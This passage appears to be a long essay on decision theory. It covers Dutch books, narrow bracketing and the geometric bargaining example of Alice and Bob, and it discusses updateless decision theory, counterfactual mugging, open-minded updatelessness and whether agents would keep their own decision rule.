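An agent can price a ticket in isolation by ignoring either what it already holds or what else it has been offered. The geometric agent made the first mistake. If it accounts for the 200 it starts with in both worlds but considers the two offers separately, it asks 56.16 for each ticket. Selling both would bring in 112.31, more than the pair is worth.

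An agent that likes risk can accept a sure loss if it ignores one offer when pricing the other. Suppose its utility is the square of its wealth, and it has 100 in cash and no tickets. It will pay up to 63.40 for either ticket alone, because the average of 136.60² and 36.60² is about 100². If it decides on each purchase separately, it pays 126.80 for a certain 100, even though it satisfies independence. If it takes the first purchase into account, it will pay only 36.60 for the second ticket.

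Alice and Bob are more like the geometric agent. The supporting weights for their Atlanta plan are 0.7 and 0.3, so an offer that adds *a* to Alice's expected utility and *b* to Bob's can raise their score only if 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* is positive. Two such offers together also have a positive weighted sum, so they can't leave both partners worse off, even if Alice and Bob judge each offer separately.

They can still end up with a combination they dislike. Suppose Alice's parents offer the couple a house next door, and her uncle offers them a share of the family business. Each offer would raise Alice's expected utility by 0.3 and lower Bob's by 0.3. Accepting one raises their score from 0.36 × 0.84 = 0.3024 to 0.66 × 0.54 = 0.3564, but accepting both lowers it to 0.96 × 0.24 = 0.2304. This isn't a Dutch book, because Alice gains, but the couple would regret treating the offers separately.

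People do make mistakes of this kind. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that someone who evaluates each decision separately will choose a stochastically dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions. A combination is stochastically dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some. The only exception is someone whose attitude to a gamble never depends on how much money they already have. In a laboratory experiment with real money, 28 percent of participants chose dominated combinations.

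The exception doesn't apply to the two tickets, which aren't independent because one pays exactly when the other doesn't. Someone who dislikes risk to the same degree at every level of wealth would value each ticket alone at less than 50, and so would sell the pair for less than 100.

### Whether coherent agents are safe

A weakness that every agent shares doesn't count against any of them. Hájek's example is that people die whether or not they obey a given rule. The classic argument therefore needs a second theorem, the *converse Dutch book theorem*, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. It shows that no Dutch book exists at prices that obey the laws of probability. At such prices, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so any finite set of bets does too, whereas a set that lost in every world would have a negative expected gain.

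Hájek thinks a weaker claim may be enough, namely that at least some agents who obey the rule are safe. The claim holds for independence, since the geometric agent obeys independence and is safe when it counts everything it holds. But this gives an agent a reason to satisfy independence only if agents who violate it are not safe, and the worst-case agent violates it but is safe under the same condition.

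This holds for other rules too. Suppose an agent has a monotone rule and accepts a bet only if the bet doesn't lower the score of its total holdings. After any finite number of bets, its score is at least as high as when it started. A set of bets that lost in every world would have lowered the score, so the agent can't have accepted such a set. This is true even if the bets arrive one at a time and the agent doesn't foresee the later ones, as long as its rule and probabilities stay the same.

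An agent doesn't have to obey the laws of probability to be safe, either. It can buy a ticket at one price and sell at a higher one. The worst-case agent, if it holds only cash, would pay at most 30 for a ticket and charge at least 70 to issue one. C. A. B. Smith showed in 1961 that agents with such prices can avoid sure loss even if their beliefs don't obey the probability laws. An agent that never pays anything for a $1 ticket and never sells one for less than $1 is perfectly safe, but it would turn down nearly every good bet.

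### What a bookmaker can still do

The proof for monotone rules assumes that the agent doesn't change how it scores its holdings, so it doesn't rule out exploitation by a bookmaker who waits for information that changes the scoring. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example that fits an agent who assigns some event a 20 percent chance. The agent considers a certain claim 50 percent likely if the event happens, but will raise this to 60 percent when it learns that the event has happened.

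1. The bookmaker sells it a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if the event happens.
2. The bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on the claim from it for 50 cents, with the deal off unless the event happens.
3. If the event happens, the bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on the claim for 60 cents.

If the event doesn't happen, the agent loses the 2 cents. If it does, the agent gains 8 cents on the first ticket but loses 10 by buying back for 60 cents what it just sold for 50, so it again loses 2 cents overall. David Lewis proved that an agent can be exploited this way if it plans to update by any rule other than adopting its earlier probabilities conditional on the evidence. Brian Skyrms proved the converse.

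Alice and Bob can update their probabilities correctly and still lose money if they drop California from their score after the news. Elga and Gustafsson showed with the two urns that agents who dislike unknown odds face the same danger. But such a loss differs from selling two tickets for less than they are worth. Patrick Maher distinguishes accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, and thinks only the second is irrational. Hájek gives an example in which accepting a sure loss is sensible, because losing a penny for certain is better than running a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

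The geometric agent would be better off in both worlds if it refused to sell its tickets for 82.84. But if a sophisticated Alice and Bob didn't pay to make the Atlanta plan final, they would switch to the Boston plan, which is worse for Alice. Their payment may be reasonable by Maher's standard, so a critic has to object to the preferences that would make them switch.

The safety proofs cover only finite sets of bets, so a bookmaker could also offer infinitely many. Hájek takes an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve loses her place in the Garden only if she eats infinitely many of them. Her problem resembles the endless series of offers with a fine for accepting them all. The three philosophers conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book.

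A simpler approach is to deal separately with people who share their money, as the trader did with Rabinowicz's husband and wife. This also works on people who differ only in their beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 40 percent chance, and both bet from their joint savings. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from Alice for 30 cents and sell the same kind of ticket to Bob for 40 cents, making 10 cents whether or not it rains.

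## Setting the scope of the policy: unforeseen offers and separate problems

A bookmaker can profit from an agent that leaves some of its holdings out of a calculation. An agent that chooses a whole policy can make a similar mistake, because the policy covers only the offers and problems the agent considered when choosing it.

### Following a plan nobody made

In a second version of Garrabrant's story, Bob gets the job offer and the couple decide to go to California. Overnight, the job's funding disappears and the employer withdraws the offer. Alice and Bob had no plan for this, but Garrabrant thinks they can still choose Atlanta if they are updateless, because they would have planned to choose it if they had considered the possibility beforehand.

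That depends on when "up front" was. Suppose Alice and Bob gave California a 5 percent chance before Bob applied. After his interview, they thought an offer was 80 percent likely. Looking back, they think there was a 10 percent chance that the employer would withdraw any offer it made. Assume also that they would pick one city for all the worlds without California. Their scores are then:

| Moment from which they judge | Chance of California | Planning on Atlanta | Planning on Boston |
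|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bob applied | 5% | 0.1404 | 0.1575 |
| After the interview | 72% | 0.2980 | 0.2580 |
| The evening of the offer | 90% | 0.3036 | 0.2850 |
| The next morning | 0% | 0.1200 | 0.1500 |

If c is the chance of California, the two plans tie when

(0.6 − 0.3c)(0.2 + 0.8c) = 0.3(0.5 + 0.5c),

which simplifies to 8c² − 9c + 1 = 0. The solutions are c = 1/8, the couple's familiar threshold of 12.5 percent, and c = 1. They therefore choose Atlanta from any moment at which the chance of California lay between the two. Every row of the table describes the same two people with the same history.

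A trader can exploit this if he can influence which moment they judge from. Suppose they have a house in Atlanta. He tells them that the job was always a long shot and that they should think back to before Bob applied. They then pay him 0.002 each to move to Boston. Next he reminds them how sure they were on the evening of the offer, and they pay another 0.002 each to move back. They have each lost 0.004 and own the same house as before, and he can repeat the process.

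This isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because a couple who saw what he was doing could settle on one moment and refuse one of the two trades. But any fixed moment would protect them equally well, so wanting to avoid exploitation gives them no reason to choose one over another. Fairness doesn't resolve the choice either, because it isn't obvious whether Bob's 90 percent chance of California on the evening of the offer or his 5 percent chance before he applied counts as having had his turn.

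The couple also have to decide which worlds to include. Suppose they thought California had a 40 percent chance, and they now choose Atlanta over Boston by 0.2496 to 0.2100. The trader then shows them that Alice had been on the shortlist for a job she knew nothing about, in a city worth 1 to her and 0.3 to Bob. That job also had a 40 percent chance, which leaves 20 percent for the world where neither job comes through. When they include both lost chances, Boston beats Atlanta by 0.3596 to 0.3584, even though neither city has changed and Alice can no longer get the job.

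None of this would affect a couple who maximised a fixed weighted sum. The lost jobs would add the same amount to each plan's sum, so they would cancel out however likely they were.

But linear updateless agents do need a starting point when their choice in one world affects what they get in another. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates refuses, while an updateless agent pays. More generally, paying is the better policy if the starting probability of heads is below 10/11.

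Demski and colleagues then suppose the coin may be biased and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its decision on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if heads looks likely enough. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses and pay. The right starting point therefore depends on what Omega takes into account, and Alice and Bob's case has no Omega to determine it.

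An unforeseen offer can make any agent regret an earlier trade. If the couple pay a removal firm and a friend then offers them a free van, they have wasted their money. An expected utility maximiser could do the same, and neither has fallen for a money pump. An agent that counts everything it holds can avoid a sure loss even from offers it didn't foresee, but only if its probabilities stay the same. The trader with the house in Atlanta succeeded because he could change the agent's probabilities.

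### Two problems with different exchange rates

Suppose Alice and Bob also have to plan their holidays. Their best plan gives each of them an expected utility of 0.4. Assume that utility adds across problems, so each partner's total is their utility from where they live plus their utility from the holidays.

If the couple score the two problems separately, they use different supporting weights. For the choice of city, with an 80 percent chance of California, Alice has a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3. For the holidays, the weights are equal. A trader makes one small offer in each problem:

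| Offer | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to live | +0.0010 | −0.0020 | 0.302400 | 0.302518 |
| Holidays | −0.0011 | +0.0012 | 0.160000 | 0.160039 |
| Both together | −0.0001 | −0.0008 | | |

Each offer raises the score of its own problem, so the couple accept both offers, and each partner ends up worse off. The trader exploits a difference in the rates at which the couple will exchange Alice's utility for Bob's. When they choose a city, they will give up as much as 2.33 units of Bob's utility for one of Alice's, but when they plan their holidays, they will give up one unit of Alice's for anything over one of Bob's. The trader gives them Alice's utility at a rate of 2 units of Bob's per unit and takes it back at a rate of about 1.09.

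The same thing can happen whenever the weights differ between two problems, but the trader can't continue forever. Every offer the couple accept moves their expected utilities, and the exchange rates get closer together. The score for the city never falls below 0.3024 and the score for the holidays never falls below 0.16, because they refuse any offer that would lower either. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the partners' totals therefore stays at or above

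(√0.3024 + √0.16)² ≈ 0.902.

It starts at 0.76 × 1.24 = 0.9424. If both partners lose the same proportion, they can lose at most about 2 percent each.

The couple avoid the loss if they score the two problems together. Accepting the offer about the city would lower their combined score from 0.9424 to 0.9421, accepting the one about the holidays would lower it to 0.9419, and accepting both would lower it to 0.9417, so they refuse both offers. They now use weights of 0.62 and 0.38 for both problems, so there is no difference in exchange rates to exploit.

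A couple with fixed weights wouldn't have needed to do this, because offers that each raise the same weighted sum can't leave both partners worse off. This holds only because utility adds across the problems. If the value of a holiday depended on where they lived, even a couple with fixed weights could go wrong by planning the holiday and the home separately, as the agent with logarithmic utility did when it priced its tickets one at a time.

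Combining problems can take a lot of work. If the couple have five policies to compare in each of ten problems, there are nearly ten million combinations. Because utility adds across problems, they can take a shortcut if lotteries are available. They guess a pair of weights, use them to pick the best policy in each problem, and add up each partner's expected utility. If the weights aren't in inverse proportion to the totals, they adjust the weights and try again. They still have to forecast the totals, which include problems they will face years from now. If they later revise the forecast, their weights will change, and a trader who deals with them before and after the revision can profit from the difference.

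Widening the scope also changes what the couple want. Suppose the rest of their lives will be worth some amount to Alice and some amount to Bob, whichever city they live in, so the choice of city makes up only part of each person's total. With an 80 percent chance of California, they now prefer the Atlanta plan unless Bob's amount is at least 0.54 below Alice's. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, they prefer Atlanta if Bob's amount is more than 0.1 above Alice's. Their preference therefore reverses only if the difference lies between those two limits.

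For example, if the rest of their lives is worth 20 to Alice and 21 to Bob, they choose Atlanta whether or not California was ever possible. If it is worth 21 to Alice and 20 to Bob, they choose Boston either way. When the totals are large, a single decision hardly affects the weights, so a couple who score everything together will often behave like expected utility maximisers with fixed weights. Garrabrant's example works best if the choice of city is a large part of what the couple care about, or if they think each decision should be fair by itself. Thinking that each decision should be fair gives them a reason to keep scoring problems separately, and they then have to accept the trader's 2 percent.

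### Committing before knowing enough

An agent may also choose its policy before it has thought of every possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it later becomes aware of a new one. They were worried about AI systems that commit early to gain an advantage over rivals. They call an agent closed-minded if it ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best.

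Open-mindedness differs from ordinary updating because it adds worlds to the list Alice and Bob started from. They add worlds when they learn that employers sometimes withdraw offers, whereas updating on the news that the job has fallen through means dropping the California worlds. A popular principle called reverse Bayesianism would have them keep the old odds of 80 to 20 between getting to California and never receiving an offer. It doesn't tell them how likely a withdrawal was, but Atlanta is still the best choice if they give it any chance up to about 54 percent, because California then keeps a chance of at least 36 percent. Philosophers have objected to reverse Bayesianism because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The couple might realise, for instance, that an employer with shaky finances was less likely to make an offer at all.

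Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. One driver moves first and can predict perfectly what the other will do. The second driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on, and nothing if she drives on while the predictor swerves. Her best policy against an ordinary predictor is always to drive on, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

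Suppose there are also crazy predictors, who drive on whatever she does. If p is the chance of meeting one, always driving on has an expected value of −10p. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor drives on has a value of −1, because ordinary predictors will foresee this and drive on too. She should adopt the second policy if p is above 1/10.

The difficulty arises when she has never heard of crazy predictors and thinks of them only when she sees the other car coming straight at her. Suppose she then decides that she should have given them a probability of 1/2 from the start. If she is open-minded, she swerves. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and will drive on to put the idea into her head. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. The closed-minded driver loses nothing to ordinary predictors but crashes into crazy ones, so refusing to learn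 has an expected value of −5 under the probability of 1/2 that the open-minded driver now accepts.

In general, an agent can't both follow the policy that is best by its revised probabilities and be safe from people who exploit its growing awareness. Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each aim and prefer the version that follows the best policy. That seems right in this example, where giving way to a few bluffers is much less bad than crashing half the time. One reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke a commitment. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent doesn't give up *expected* value, judged by probabilities that include the drivers it had overlooked.

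The driver maximises expected utility, so this problem affects linear updateless agents as much as it affects Alice and Bob. The same is true of a problem that Demski raised in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose you see Omega's coin land heads and you pay. A week later, Omega asks the same question about the same toss. The coin still has an even chance under your starting probabilities, so if you were right to pay the first time, you seem to be right to pay again, and every week after that. At $10 a week, you lose $520 in a year. The policy isn't dominated, because you would have received ten times as much if the coin had landed tails. Still, many people who would pay once will doubt that they should keep paying.

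Open-minded agents can also revise their starting probabilities without discovering any new possibility. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three people who wrote the original proposal said that agents may do so after reflecting on how one should set such probabilities. This would let an agent correct foolish starting probabilities, but it gives a persuasive trader another way to influence the agent's choice.

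### No neutral place to stop

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, argues that the difficulty is unavoidable. An agent that learns more can respond better to its situation. But if its actions depend on what it learns about other people, they can manipulate it, as the predictor manipulates the open-minded driver. An agent that commits early avoids this, but has to rely on whatever it happened to believe at the time. There are endless intermediate positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and Soto thinks none is right for every agent. There is always more to learn, and an agent can't tell in advance which information will help it and which it will wish it had ignored.

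Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use wouldn't protect an agent from exploitation, because that decision would itself depend on all the information, and other people could take advantage of this in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on the information, the agent would be updateless. He also worries about what happens when two updateless agents meet. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to give way will want to commit to driving on before she learns anything that might change her mind, and if both drivers reason like this, they crash.

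The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid of information. He wrote that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, and that it never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody deliberately punishes it for knowing something. Soto agreed with this description but said his argument didn't depend on the agent being afraid. The agent still has to decide, from its starting beliefs, which of its later actions should depend on which information. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently, and some will do badly when they meet.

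Yudkowsky's point fits the case of Alice and Bob, whose best available score went up when they could wait for news about the job. But that score depends on the probabilities they started with, and his point doesn't show that an agent's starting beliefs are good enough to commit to or that two agents' beliefs will be compatible.

One reader proposed that agents update on the results of their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. Agents would then have no reason to avoid thinking, and could still cooperate in many of the cases that make updatelessness attractive. Soto doubted that one can cleanly separate calculation from observation. He also thought that some agents might gain by refusing to update on calculations, and that agents following the proposal would then lose to them. The reader accepted that the proposal might sometimes lose some value, but thought this better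 than the alternative.

Demski considers the need for a starting point a real drawback of updateless decision theory. In a later essay, he notes that an agent that updates can work out what to do from its current beliefs and desires, whereas an updateless agent also needs the probabilities it began with, which are hard to identify for a real agent. In *Geometric UDT*, he tried to turn some of the ideas behind open-mindedness into a formula. He believes the parties to its bargain could be rival views about the correct starting probabilities, as well as about what people value. The agent could then no longer ignore one view completely because another had more weight at the start. But this version would have the same trouble with products of zero as the original.

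### Whether an agent would keep its own rule

An agent with doubts about its rule might want to replace it. Demski and colleagues study when an agent has no such wish, a property they call *tiling*. Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses a whole policy by its expected utility under its initial probabilities. They assume that for every policy in which the agent modifies itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. The two policies then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

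The argument also works for Alice and Bob, although the theorem is about expected utility. If each partner's expected utility depends only on what the couple do, then two policies with the same outward behaviour give the same product of expected utilities. Violating independence therefore gives an updateless couple no reason to change themselves. A couple who update and foresee that they will switch to Boston have a reason to change themselves, and would pay to do so.

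Demski and colleagues don't find their theorem very satisfying, because no powerful agent could choose its entire policy in one calculation. The couple face the same obstacle when they try to score all their problems together. A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, asking what action it would have wanted at the start for its current situation. But such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Since someone tells it which try it is on, it treats the two choices as separate. It presses red if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it presses green on the other try.

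To prove that this second type of agent wouldn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues need much stronger assumptions. The agent has to know which decision rule it follows, expect no coordination failures, and estimate the value of its future choices as well as if it already knew what they were. They compare the last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also let each self-modification change only one of the agent's responses.

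The theorems treat self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes this by having the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its thinking. He considers this an incremental improvement. In his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he traces the project to a conference where Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by letting separate instances of an updateless agent communicate. An agent that could send itself a message could handle the two buttons more easily.

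None of these results shows that an agent should keep relying on its starting beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent with limited computing power begins with terrible ones because it hasn't had time to think. They want it to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They say an updateless agent that maximises expected utility does this in a given situation if its choice there has almost no effect on how well it does in other situations or on how likely those situations are.

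Alice and Bob can meet this condition and still not act as if they had updated. Where they live if the job falls through doesn't affect their life in California or their chance of getting there. But California still affects their choice, because it changes how much weight each partner gets. A bad estimate of Bob's chances can therefore lead them to choose the wrong city, even with no predictor involved. A linear updateless agent could choose between the same two cities without making any estimate.
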